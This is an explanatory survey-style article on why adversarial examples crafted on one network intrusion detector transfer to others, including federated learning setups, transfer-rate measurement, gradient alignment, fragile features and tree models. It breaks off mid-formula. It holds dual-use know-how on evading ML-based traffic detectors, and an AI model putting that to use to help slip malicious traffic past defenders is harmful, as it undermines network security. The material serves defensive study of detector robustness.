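# Transfer of adversarial examples between distributed and federated intrusion detectors

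## Intrusion detectors, federated training and adversarial examples

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic and labels it benign or malicious. Signature-based detectors compare traffic with a library of patterns from past attacks, so they miss any attack that isn't in the library. Anomaly-based detectors model normal behaviour and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it, which catches some new attacks but also produces false alarms (see the survey *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System*, Agrawal, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021). Many recent detectors use a machine-learned model to label traffic.

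An attacker can alter malicious traffic so that such a model labels it benign. An alteration worked out on one model often fools another that the attacker has never seen, an effect called transfer. Transfer matters to anyone who runs more than one detector. In federated learning, where several networks train a detector together without pooling their traffic, the members end up with identical or closely related models, and one of the members may be hostile.

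### From packets to a verdict

Suppose an infected camera sends 20 packets totalling 12,000 bytes to a server over two seconds. A capture program records the packets, and a feature extractor reduces them to flow features, which are numbers that summarise one connection: duration 2 seconds, 20 packets, 12,000 bytes, and from these an average of 600 bytes per packet and 6,000 bytes per second. A classifier uses these features to compute a probability that the connection is malicious, say 0.93. If the threshold is 0.5, the detector raises an alarm. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, write feature extraction and classification as x = φ(t) and q = f(x), where t is the traffic, φ the extractor, x the feature list, f the classifier and q the probability.

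Real feature lists are longer. CIC-IDS2017, a Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity benchmark used throughout this literature, has 78 features. The classifier receives only the feature values, so it gives the same label to different packet sequences whose values match.

Some detectors work on packet sequences instead. *DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) describes one for household devices. The system turns each packet into a symbol based on seven characteristics, including direction, length and protocol, and a recurrent neural network estimates each symbol's probability given the symbols before it. A packet with a probability below 0.01 counts as anomalous, and the system raises an alarm when the share of anomalous packets in a window passes a threshold. On more than 30 consumer devices, it detected 95.6% of attacks and raised no false alarms. To evade such a detector, an attacker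 has to make a whole sequence look probable rather than shift a few totals.

### Four arrangements, and forests

The simplest way to protect many sites is to train one model and copy it everywhere. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (Jameel, Ghosh and El Gamal, 2025) describes a centralised scheme in which every node sends its data to a server, the server trains a model on all of it, and the nodes run copies with no local training. Any input features that fool one copy then fool all of them, so transfer is no obstacle to the attacker.

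Alternatively, each site can train its own sensor and share only its alarms. *The Shape of Alerts* (2018) describes systems in which a global detector collects the alerts of local ones and either clusters them or counts them, raising an overall alarm when the count within a window of space and time passes a threshold. The global detector may be one central node, a tier in a hierarchy or a function spread over peers. A central node that does all the analysis can reach higher detection rates, according to *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025), but it is also a single point of failure. If five sensors see the same connection and the global detector requires three alerts to raise an alarm, an attacker's altered connection has to evade at least three of the five. How often it succeeds depends on how well alterations transfer between models that different people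 trained on different data.

Federated learning lies between these two. In each round, the server sends the current global model to selected clients. Each client trains the model on its own traffic and returns the new weights (its adjustable numbers). The server combines these into the next global model, and rounds continue until performance is good enough. In *DÏoT*, by its own account the first federated system for anomaly-based intrusion detection, the clients are the gateways of small home and office networks, and a service provider combines their weights.

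The usual rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, call the most employed aggregation algorithm. With K clients, of which client k holds n_k training samples out of n in total, the new global weights are

w = p_1·w_1 + p_2·w_2 + … + p_K·w_K, with p_k = n_k / n.

If one client has 30,000 flows and ends its training with a certain weight at 0.2, and another has 10,000 flows and ends with the same weight at 0.6, the global value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. FedProx, a common variant, adds the penalty (μ/2)·‖w − w_t‖² to each client's ordinary loss, where w_t is the global model that the client received and μ sets how strongly the penalty holds the client near it. *Adaptive and Proximal Federated Optimization for Transferable Network Intrusion Detection* (Salvi,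 Hafiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version that adds the penalty's gradient, μ(w − w_t), to the loss gradient at every local training step.

Under plain FedAvg every client runs the same global model, so a finished federation looks to an outside attacker much like the first arrangement. Personalised federated learning leaves each client with a somewhat different model. In one method that *Sentinel* (2025) reviews, the clients share a base that turns raw features into a representation, and each keeps its own final layers, the classifier head, which classify that representation. A simpler method, which Jameel and colleagues discuss, is for each node to retrain the global model on local data before using it. The gain in accuracy can be modest. Azad (2026), in *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection*, combined personalisation with several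 tiers of averaging on CICIDS2017 and reported an F1-score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.9294 on a four-class task across clients, against 0.9140 for models that each client trained alone. Accuracy figures do not measure how much the personalised models differ from one another, which is the quantity of interest for transfer.

Some federated detectors have no weights to average. A random forest, for example, is a collection of decision trees that vote, and two trees can't be sensibly averaged. In *A Federated Random Forest Solution for Secure Distributed Machine Learning* (2025), the server therefore draws trees at random from each client's forest, equally or in proportion to weights assigned to the clients, and combines them into one global forest. *BRFID* (2026) keeps all the trees. Three clients train 100 each, and the 300 trees decide by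 majority vote. An altered flow has to fool more than half of the 300 trees, so fooling only one client's 100 is not enough.

### When the clients' data differ

Averaging works best when the clients' data look alike. Samples are independent and identically distributed (IID) when they are drawn independently from one distribution; client datasets drawn from different distributions are non-IID. For example, a hospital's traffic might contain many port scans and no backdoor connections, while a factory's contains the reverse. The hospital's model learns to recognise scans and the factory's learns to recognise backdoors, so local training moves their weights in different directions. The averaged model may then detect each attack less well than the model that specialised in it. Clients' data can differ in their labels, as here, or in their features or quantity.

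Belarbi, Mavromatis and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Deep Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, produced such a split from TON-IoT, a dataset of traffic recorded on a testbed of connected devices. They gave each of ten clients the traffic to one destination address. Client 8 received 680,480 records, all but 34 of them scans. Client 10 received 425,249, of which 423,122 were backdoor traffic. Client 10 had nearly all the backdoor examples but only about 2.6% of all the records, so FedAvg would give it a weight of only about 2.6%.

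A centrally trained model reached an F1-score of 94%, whereas two federated models that started from random weights reached 54% and 42%. FedProx did better than FedAvg, and starting from a pre-trained model raised the score by more than 20%, but the centralised detector still scored much higher. These figures are from 2023 and come from one deliberately harsh split of the data, and later methods have narrowed such gaps in some settings. Azad still cites the trouble global models have with non-IID attacks as the reason for personalising them. Non-IID data also matter for evasion because they affect how closely an attacker's own data resemble the target model's training data.

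### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misclassify it. In intrusion detection, it is nearly always malicious traffic that the detector labels benign. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens when the finished model is in use, and the attacker changes only its inputs. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker corrupts the data or, in a federated system, sends harmful model updates to the server. A hostile client can do either, and may well take part in training without poisoning it so that it can evade the detector afterwards.

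In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on a surrogate model, whose internals are open to inspection, and then uses them against the target model, the detector to be evaded. Some papers call the surrogate the "source" or "substitute" model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies the strict version, on models outside network security, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while preparing the examples. Their success against the target has much to do with the two models relying on similar features of the data.

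NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may still be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights, or the features the detector computes. Security research often assumes that the attacker knows the features, which is not especially unrealistic because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, developers often publish them.

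Papers apply these labels differently, however. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, call an attack grey-box if it reads the target's confidence scores, while NIST classifies the same attack as black-box. Zhang and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the extractor, and call a case grey-box when the attacker knows it exactly. Comparing what the attacker knew or could access in each experiment is safer than comparing the labels. In a federation, this depends heavily on whether the attacker is an outsider or a client, because the server routinely sends models to clients.

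### Why traffic is harder to alter than an image

Much of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from image classifiers. Images are easy for an attacker to alter because any pixel can take any valid colour, independently of its neighbours, and the result is still an image. Rosenberg and colleagues contrast this with a network packet, which must keep both a valid structure and its malicious function.

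Zhang and colleagues sort the restrictions on traffic into four groups. The altered traffic must retain its attack function. It must obey its protocol, so that some fields can hold only certain values. Each feature must stay within a valid range. And features that depend on one another must continue to agree. The connection from the infected camera shows how the last restriction works. Suppose a surrogate model indicates that 2,000 bytes per second would look benign:

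| | Duration | Packets | Bytes | Bytes per second | Mean gap between packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original connection | 2 s | 20 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 0.105 s |
| Only the rate altered | 2 s | 20 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 0.105 s |
| Same packets, sent more slowly | 6 s | 20 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 0.316 s |

No traffic could produce the middle row, because 12,000 bytes in two seconds is 6,000 bytes per second. The bottom row is possible, but it also changes the duration and the gap between packets, and either change might make the classifier more likely to raise an alarm again. Slowing down may also defeat the purpose of the attack, because a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server does a third of the damage per second at a third of the rate.

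Some features are outside the attacker's control. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts flow features into those the attacker can modify directly, those calculated from them, and those that must stay fixed. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) lets its attacker change 42 features of CIC-IDS2017 flows, mostly related to what the attacker sends and when, but not the server's replies. It also sets a budget for the size of each change. At the smallest budget, a typical feature grows by a factor of about 1.18, and at the largest budget in the study's realistic range, it roughly doubles. Limiting each feature separately does not ensure that linked features stay consistent with each other.

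Ignoring these restrictions inflates the results. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) checked examples made from botnet traffic against the known relations between features. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack from image research that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the model's loss, produced no valid examples. FENCE, an attack that builds the relations into its steps, produced only valid ones. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested transfer by crafting examples on a small neural network and trying them on other types of traffic classifier, before and after discarding the invalid ones. After filtering, its measure of attack severity fell sharply in most cases, including by 52.10% for one attack on a support vector machine and by 44.18% for another on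 a random forest, but it rose slightly for one attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier.

The restrictions do not make evasion impossible, so relying on them as a defence would be a mistake. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports a success rate just under 50% for an attacker who controlled only five randomly chosen features out of 41 in network-intrusion data.

### Changing features and changing packets

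In most of the experiments above, the attacker edits feature values after extraction, whereas a real attacker has to send packets that produce the desired values. Working back from features to packets is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) considers it a serious barrier because, even when the desired features look valid, there is no guarantee that any achievable packet sequence comes close to them. Altering real traffic also changes features that the attacker did not intend to change, such as the inter-packet gap in the table. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Pierazzi and colleagues, calls these side-effect features and concludes that success rates measured on features systematically overestimate what an attacker could achieve with traffic.

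Recent studies are more open about this than older ones. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) keeps packet and byte counts whole and non-negative, but states that this does not guarantee a flow anyone could send. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) found that just saving the altered traffic to a packet file and reading it back in removed some of the alterations' effect. *PLAA* (2026) instead generates the features of one packet after another and computes the flow features from those, so that the totals agree by construction.

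Some attacks alter live packets. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites one that chooses changes to packets as they are sent and evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time. Researchers often do not check that the altered traffic still did its harm. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) made this criticism of packet-level attacks, and *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, a 2021 review, found no formal criteria for a valid adversarial flow. An evasion rate therefore means rather little unless one knows whether the researchers changed features or packets.

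### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of successful surrogate attacks that also succeed on the target, counting only inputs that both models classified correctly to begin with. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines it as a conditional probability. For a surrogate F, a target G, and an attack A that turns an input x with true label y into A(x),

transfer rate = P[ G(A(x)) ≠ y, given that F(x) = G(x) = y and F(A(x)) ≠ y ].

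Suppose there are 1,000 malicious flows, and both models detect 900 of them. The other 100 drop out, since an alteration deserves no credit for a flow that one of the detectors would have missed anyway. After alteration, 600 of the 900 evade the surrogate, and 240 of those 600 also evade the target. The transfer rate is 240/600, or 40%. As a share of all 900 flows, however, only 240, about 27%, are known to evade the target. (Some of the 300 that failed on the surrogate might evade it too, but the transfer rate leaves them out, and an attacker relying on the surrogate would have little reason to send them.)

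The two percentages measure different things. If a weaker attack fools the surrogate on only 150 flows, and 60 of those evade the target, the transfer rate is again 40%, but the known evasions fall to under 7% of the 900. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* prefers the conditional figure because it separates transfer from the strength of the attack and the accuracy of the models. A defender who wants to know how much malicious traffic will get through also needs the percentage of the 900.

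Published numbers do not always follow this definition. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), an image study, uses samples that every surrogate and target classifies correctly before the attack, which meets the first condition. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports average attack success rates across several target detectors, such as 0.53 for one attack and 0.47 for another. These rates are comparable to transfer rates only if the denominator is the number of flows that had already fooled the surrogate.

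Some papers on federated intrusion detection use "transferability" in a different sense, to mean that a detector recognises a class of attack on which a client never trained. Jameel and colleagues use the word this way, as do Salvi and colleagues, whose experiment on CIC-IDS2017 had 11 clients with one attack class each. They called an ordered pair of clients transferable if a model from the first exceeded 70% accuracy on the second's test data, with benign and malicious traffic weighted equally. FedAvg gave 42 transferable pairs out of 110, and the FedProx-like method at its strongest setting gave 48. No traffic in that test was altered to evade detection. A high count is good for the defender, unlike a high transfer rate for adversarial examples. The count also doesn't predict that rate in any obvious way, since a federation could become better at recognising unfamiliar attacks while its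 members' models became more alike, and so easier to fool with the same adversarial examples.

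## Why an example made on one model fools another

The simplest explanation of transfer between separately trained detectors assumes that both models are roughly linear near the flow in question, so that one can calculate how far a step chosen on the surrogate moves the target's output. Other explanations focus on where models place the boundary between benign and malicious traffic, or on which regularities they learn from the data. These explanations are mostly compatible, but they emphasize different factors when the two detectors come from different networks. Most of the evidence for them comes from images and Android apps rather than network traffic.

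### A step along the surrogate's gradient

A model's loss on an input measures how wrong its output is. For a malicious flow, the loss is high when the detector gives the flow a low malicious score. The input gradient lists how fast the loss rises with each feature, and it points in the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest.

Write g_S for the surrogate's gradient at a flow x and g_T for the target's gradient at the same flow. The attacker can't compute g_T, and so takes a step of length e along g_S instead:

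δ = e · g_S / ‖g_S‖.

Dividing by ‖g_S‖, the length of the gradient, keeps only its direction. If the step is small, the target's loss changes almost in a straight line, and the rise is the dot product of the step and the target's gradient (multiply matching entries and add the results):

L_T(x + δ) − L_T(x) ≈ δ · g_T = e · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. This derivation comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, who compare it with the white-box case. An attacker with full access would step along g_T itself, so that cos θ = 1 and the loss rises by e · ‖g_T‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box attack's effect that survives the transfer. At 0.5, the attacker gets half the rise from the same step. At zero the step achieves nothing, and below zero it makes the target more confident that the flow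 is malicious.

The approximation is good for small changes, and for larger ones if the target is close to linear. It also assumes that the attacker's budget limits the Euclidean length of the change. If the budget instead limits each feature separately, the best first-order step moves every feature by its full allowance, up or down according to the sign of g_S. Transfer then depends on whether the two gradients have the same sign on the features to which the target is most sensitive. In either case the features need a common scale, because an angle computed from a mixture of bytes and seconds would depend on the units.

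### A linear example

Suppose each detector multiplies two scaled features by its weights, adds a constant, and raises an alarm if the score is above zero. The first-order account is exact for such a model. The surrogate has weights (3, 4), and three possible targets have weights (4, 3), (5, 0) and (4, −3). A malicious flow scores 2 on all four models. Each weight vector has length 5, so an attacker who knew a model's weights could evade it with a step just over 0.40.

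The attacker knows only the surrogate, so it steps against the surrogate's weights, in the direction −(0.6, 0.8). A step of length e lowers the surrogate's score by 5e, which is enough to evade it when e exceeds 0.40. The same step lowers the score of the target (4, 3) by 4 × 0.6e + 3 × 0.8e = 4.8e, which brings it below zero when e exceeds 0.42. The table gives the step length at which each model fails, both for this attack and for an attacker who can lower only one of the two features.

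| Model | Cosine with surrogate | Both features | First feature only | Second feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate (3, 4) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Target (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Target (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | never |
| Target (4, −3) | 0 | never | 0.50 | never |

When the attacker changes both features, the attack never evades the target (4, −3), because lowering the second feature adds to its score exactly what lowering the first takes away. When the attacker can change only the first feature, evading the surrogate takes a larger change, 0.67, but a change of 0.50 evades both (4, 3) and (4, −3), and a change of 0.40 evades (5, 0). Any change large enough to evade the surrogate now evades all three targets, because the attacker can no longer change the second feature, on which the models disagreed.

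Restricting the attacker to the second feature has the opposite effect. A change of 0.50 is enough to evade the surrogate, but evading (4, 3) takes 0.67. Changing this feature has no effect on (5, 0) and raises the malicious score of (4, −3). An attacker guided only by the surrogate would still choose this feature, because the surrogate gives it the larger weight. So restricting features helps transfer when the models' weights on the remaining features have the same sign, which the attacker can't determine from the surrogate alone.

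Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar gain on traffic features. Their method limits the attack to features that matter to the surrogate's predictions and are easy to exploit. On the botnet part of CIC-IDS2017, this improved transfer by 30% on average when the surrogate combined several kinds of model. When the surrogate was a single neural network, the selection made little difference against ordinary classifiers but helped considerably against two anomaly detectors.

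### Size, alignment and stability

One of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues say affect transfer is the size of the target's input gradient, ‖g_T‖, which depends on the target alone. A target with large gradients is easy to fool with any reasonably aligned step. Regularisation, which penalises complicated models during training, tends to make the gradients smaller. However, gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their experiments, a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

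Gradient alignment is the cosine in the derivation. Unlike gradient size, it is a property of a pair of models, so it can be used to rank possible surrogates for one target or to assess how similar a federation's clients are. An outside attacker can't measure it directly because that requires the target's gradient.

The last factor is how much the surrogate's loss would vary if the attacker trained it again on a fresh sample from the same source. For an input x with label y, this is the variance of the loss over training sets:

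V = E[L_S(x, y)²] − (E[L_S(x, y)])².

If three retrained surrogates compute losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the same flow, the variance V is about 0.007. If the losses are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is the same but V is about 0.107. The variance matters because an attacker usually takes many steps and ends near a local peak of the surrogate's loss. On an unstable surrogate, that peak may be due to the particular training sample and have no counterpart in the target's loss.

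Demontis and colleagues tested these factors by training targets to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for each target and a different 5,900 for each surrogate. They repeated this ten times. Better-aligned pairs produced more similar adversarial changes, and the transferred attacks did damage closer to that of a white-box attack. Examples from simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates transferred better on average, even when the attacker had only a fifth of the surrogate training images. These examples also needed larger changes, which matter little in an image but might stop a traffic attack from working.

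The main findings also held for Android malware detection, where the attack could only add features to an app, and at most 30, so that the malware would still work. Malware detection is closer to intrusion detection than digit recognition is, but the data still isn't network traffic.

In both experiments, the surrogate and target learned from samples of the same data, but detectors on different networks would learn from different traffic. Port scans often produce very short connections, whereas a backdoor may hold one open for hours. A detector trained mostly on scans might learn to treat short connections as suspicious, while one trained mostly on backdoors might learn to treat long ones as suspicious. Their gradients with respect to duration would then have opposite signs, so the second detector would be more likely to flag a scan that had been lengthened to evade the first. On this account,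 differences in traffic reduce transfer to the extent that they make the detectors' gradients point in different directions, and some differences may have little effect on those directions.

One explanation for transfer is that adversarial changes align with models' weight vectors. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces this idea to work by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015, and cites a later finding that it does not hold for large models trained on the ImageNet image collection. *RobustBlack* (2024), which tests black-box attacks on defended image models, notes conflicting results on whether more stable examples, those from flatter regions of the loss, transfer better.

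An attacker also can't learn much about a single attempt from an average transfer rate. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a specific example would transfer to an unseen model. This matters if one failed attempt is enough to get the attacker noticed.

### Nearby boundaries

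A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its label changes. In the linear example, the step crosses the surrogate's boundary at 0.40 and the boundary of target (4, 3) at 0.42. An attacker who stops at 0.41 evades only the surrogate, and one who continues to 0.45 evades both. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, call the gap between two such crossings the inter-boundary distance. For models f and h and a direction d from an input x,

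inter-boundary distance = | dist_d(f, x) − dist_d(h, x) |,

where dist_d is how far one must travel from x along d before the model's label changes. If the gap is small, going slightly too far on the surrogate is enough to carry the example across the target's boundary too.

Tramèr and colleagues measured these distances for handwritten digits and Android malware, using logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks. They measured along an adversarial direction, the direction to the nearest input of another class, and a random direction. In most cases the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to the surrogate's boundary. For one pair of neural networks on digits, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. The attack could move an input by 5, more than enough,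 on average, to cross both boundaries. The gaps were much larger when the surrogate was a support vector machine, which the study attributed to how its software handled ten classes.

The same study asked how many different directions work. To first order, if each change has to achieve at least a fraction α of the effect of a full step along the gradient, the greatest number of mutually perpendicular changes is

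k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where d is the number of input features. An attacker who needs the full effect has one direction, one who needs half of it has four, and one who needs a fifth has 25, provided there are at least 25 features. A generous budget therefore opens up many independent ways to fool a model, some of which are likely to work on another model as well. On digits, two fully connected networks gave an average of 44.28 such directions on the surrogate, and 24.87 of them transferred. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%.

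Two convolutional networks, the type usually used for images, shared far fewer adversarial directions. The surrogate had 15.18 on average, of which only 2.24 transferred. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) adds that the directions found this way don't fully describe the space of adversarial examples, but are a good indicator of its size. On flow features the space is presumably smaller than the formula suggests, because many perpendicular changes would break the relations between features.

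The boundaries of detectors trained on different networks are probably close together around flows similar to examples in both training sets, and farther apart where only one set has examples. A larger overshoot could make up for a moderate gap, but it would not help against a target like (4, −3), whose boundary does not lie in the chosen direction.

Tramèr and colleagues also showed that two accurate but fragile models need not share any adversarial examples. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish 3s from 7s. Both exceeded 98% accuracy, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred. They then altered two central pixels so that they had matching signs in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The quadratic model relied on this pattern because it can multiply pixels together, which the linear model cannot do. Each model was still easy to fool with small changes, but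 its adversarial examples no longer worked on the other.

They similarly suggest that if two models are trained on separate sets of features, examples made on one would not affect the other, although examples made on a model that used all the features would probably affect both. This protection is weaker for network traffic, because a single change to the packets, such as sending them more slowly, can alter features from both sets.

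### Predictive but fragile features

Different models may have nearby decision boundaries because of the data they learn from. Tramèr and colleagues shifted each image of a 3 towards the average 7 and each image of a 7 towards the average 3, without consulting any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. On Android malware data, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. The models were vulnerable in the same direction because they had learned the same difference between the classes.

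Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, develop this into a general explanation. They define a feature as any number that a model could compute from its input, including the columns of a flow record and the quantities that a neural network learns internally. Labels y are +1 or −1, and each feature f is scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, and robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] remains positive, where the minimum is over all the changes δ that the attacker can make.

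Suppose a timing statistic averages +0.5 for malicious flows and −0.5 for benign ones, which makes its usefulness 0.5. An adversary who can shift it by 0.7 can reduce its usefulness to −0.2, so that it points to the wrong label. An equally useful statistic that can be shifted by only 0.1 keeps a usefulness of at least 0.4. Ordinary training optimizes for accuracy, so it does not distinguish between the two. Models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features, and an attacker who exploits one on the surrogate will then fool the target too.

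The main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain information useful for classification. The researchers altered each image slightly so that a standard model assigned it to a different class, then gave it that wrong label. To a person, one of these images might look like a frog mislabelled "truck". They then trained a new model on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered ones. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the model reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training. It still reached 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, so that what a person could see in the images was consistently paired with the wrong class. The small changes must therefore have carried patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

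To link this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on images relabelled in that consistent way. The architectures that learned most from those images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made on the original model. This is a correlation, and all five architectures were image classifiers.

Rosenberg and colleagues use the idea to explain why adversarial examples transfer between different kinds of classifier in security. If it holds for detectors trained on different networks, architecture should matter less than whether the two sets of traffic contain the same fragile regularities. If one network's malicious traffic all came through a slow link, delay would predict attacks only on that network, and an example that exploited the delay should fail elsewhere. Two detectors trained on the same benchmark share the quirks of its testbed, which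 may make transfer look easier than it would be between real networks.

The one direct test on traffic gives this account qualified support. Zhang and colleagues scored each flow feature for its importance to the model's predictions and for its sensitivity, meaning how well an attack succeeded when it changed only that feature. For botnet traffic in CIC-IDS2017, flow duration and minimum idle time counted as fragile, while mean packet length counted as robust. Attacks succeeded less often as the researchers removed fragile features, and barely worked once all of them were gone. Models trained only on the fragile features were still highly accurate. The removal test is nearly circular, however, because features were classed as fragile partly for being easy to attack. The accuracy result is more informative because it shows that a detector can do well on a benchmark while relying on features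 that an attacker can easily change.

Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues report that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features. These examples did not transfer, and a model trained on them learned nothing useful. This suggests that fragile features may explain transfer better than they explain adversarial examples in general. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge Goh's finding that robust features that leaked into the altered images could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment.

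A more recent paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. If this is right, the cause lies at least partly in how a network stores what it has learned, and two detectors trained on the same traffic could have different weaknesses.

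### Why transfer can work in only one direction

The cosine between two models' gradients is the same whichever model the attacker starts from, but the gradients may differ in length, so an example may transfer in only one direction. For instance, the earlier surrogate, with weights (3, 4), and a second model with weights (6, 8) have gradients with a cosine of 1. If a flow scores 2 on both, it must move just over 0.40 to evade the surrogate but only just over 0.20 to evade the second model. An attacker who works on the surrogate and stops just after 0.40 therefore evades both, while one who works on the second model and stops just after 0.20 has covered only half the distance needed to evade the surrogate.

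The surrogate's stability also affects transfer. With a smooth surrogate, the attacker tends to find changes that work on many models. A complicated surrogate has local peaks in its loss that other models may not share, and the attack can settle on one of them. This fits the results of Demontis and colleagues, in which simple surrogates did well against both simple and complicated targets.

Adversarially trained models learn from adversarial examples with their correct labels. *RobustBlack* cites evidence that examples made on ordinary image networks do not transfer to these models. In the other direction, *Defense That Attacks* trained 36 image models and found that the adversarially trained ones produced more transferable examples than the ordinary ones. The fragile-feature account offers a plausible explanation. An ordinary model uses both robust and fragile features, so it is vulnerable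 to an attack on the robust ones. An adversarially trained model has learned to ignore most of the fragile features that an attack on an ordinary model would exploit.

### Trees

The first-order account does not hold for decision trees. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and gives the same output to every input that ends in the same leaf. Its output changes only in jumps at the thresholds, so its input gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tiny change can still alter the output if the input lies just beside a threshold, although the formula implies that no small change will. An attacker who uses a tree as a surrogate therefore has no gradient to show which way to change the input.

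In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) ran an early large comparison of transfer within and across kinds of model, using handwritten digits. They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 images. Over 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and at least 49% transferred between deep neural networks. When they then tested transfer across kinds, a decision tree was the most vulnerable target, misclassifying between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples depending on which kind of model they were made on. The deep network was the least vulnerable, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27%.

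Part of this difference may come from how the researchers made the examples. On most surrogates, they matched the average size of the changes at 11.5% by their measure, but the attack on trees had no setting for size, and its changes averaged only 1.05%. Examples made on a tree were therefore much less likely to fool other models. The study also counted an example as a success if it was classified as any of the nine wrong digits. Transferring an example together with a chosen wrong label is known to be harder, but Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect a binary detector, because each input has only one possible wrong label. A detector that names the type of attack is a little different, since a scan mistaken for a backdoor still raises an alarm.

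How easily an attack fools a tree model depends on how many features it changes. Demontis and colleagues found that small changes to digit images easily fooled random forests. One tree distinguished an 8 from a 9 by whether a particular pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that shifts nearly every pixel a little is likely to cross some threshold on every path through a tree. On Android malware, where the attack changed only a few features, the forests were much more robust because few of their trees used those features. Traffic attacks could resemble either case, since some change a few features and others, such as slowing down a connection, change many.

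On traffic data, tree models have resisted examples made on neural networks. In two parts of CIC-IDS2017, examples that Zhang and colleagues made on a small neural network fooled XGBoost, which builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it, only 0.64% and 3.40% of the time. Against other neural networks, the average was about 50%. They found the same pattern on botnet traffic from Kitsune, a dataset recorded on a network of video devices, using an attack that changes the most influential features. It succeeded 89.97% of the time against a neural network, 7.35% against XGBoost and never against a random forest. Examples transferred better between random forests and XGBoost, but those made on either transferred poorly to other kinds of model. These results reverse the order that Papernot and colleagues found, though that earlier work tested a single tree rather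 than combinations of trees, and used digits rather than traffic.

An attacker can still get a direction from a tree by comparing its outputs at separate points. Suppose a tree's malicious score is 0.9 above 5,500 bytes per second and 0.2 below. At 6,000 the gradient is zero, but the scores at 6,000 and 5,000 differ by 0.7, which is enough to show that sending more slowly helps. Zhang and colleagues estimate such slopes from random nearby points:

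estimated gradient = average of (1/σ) · [g(x + σu) − g(x)] · u,

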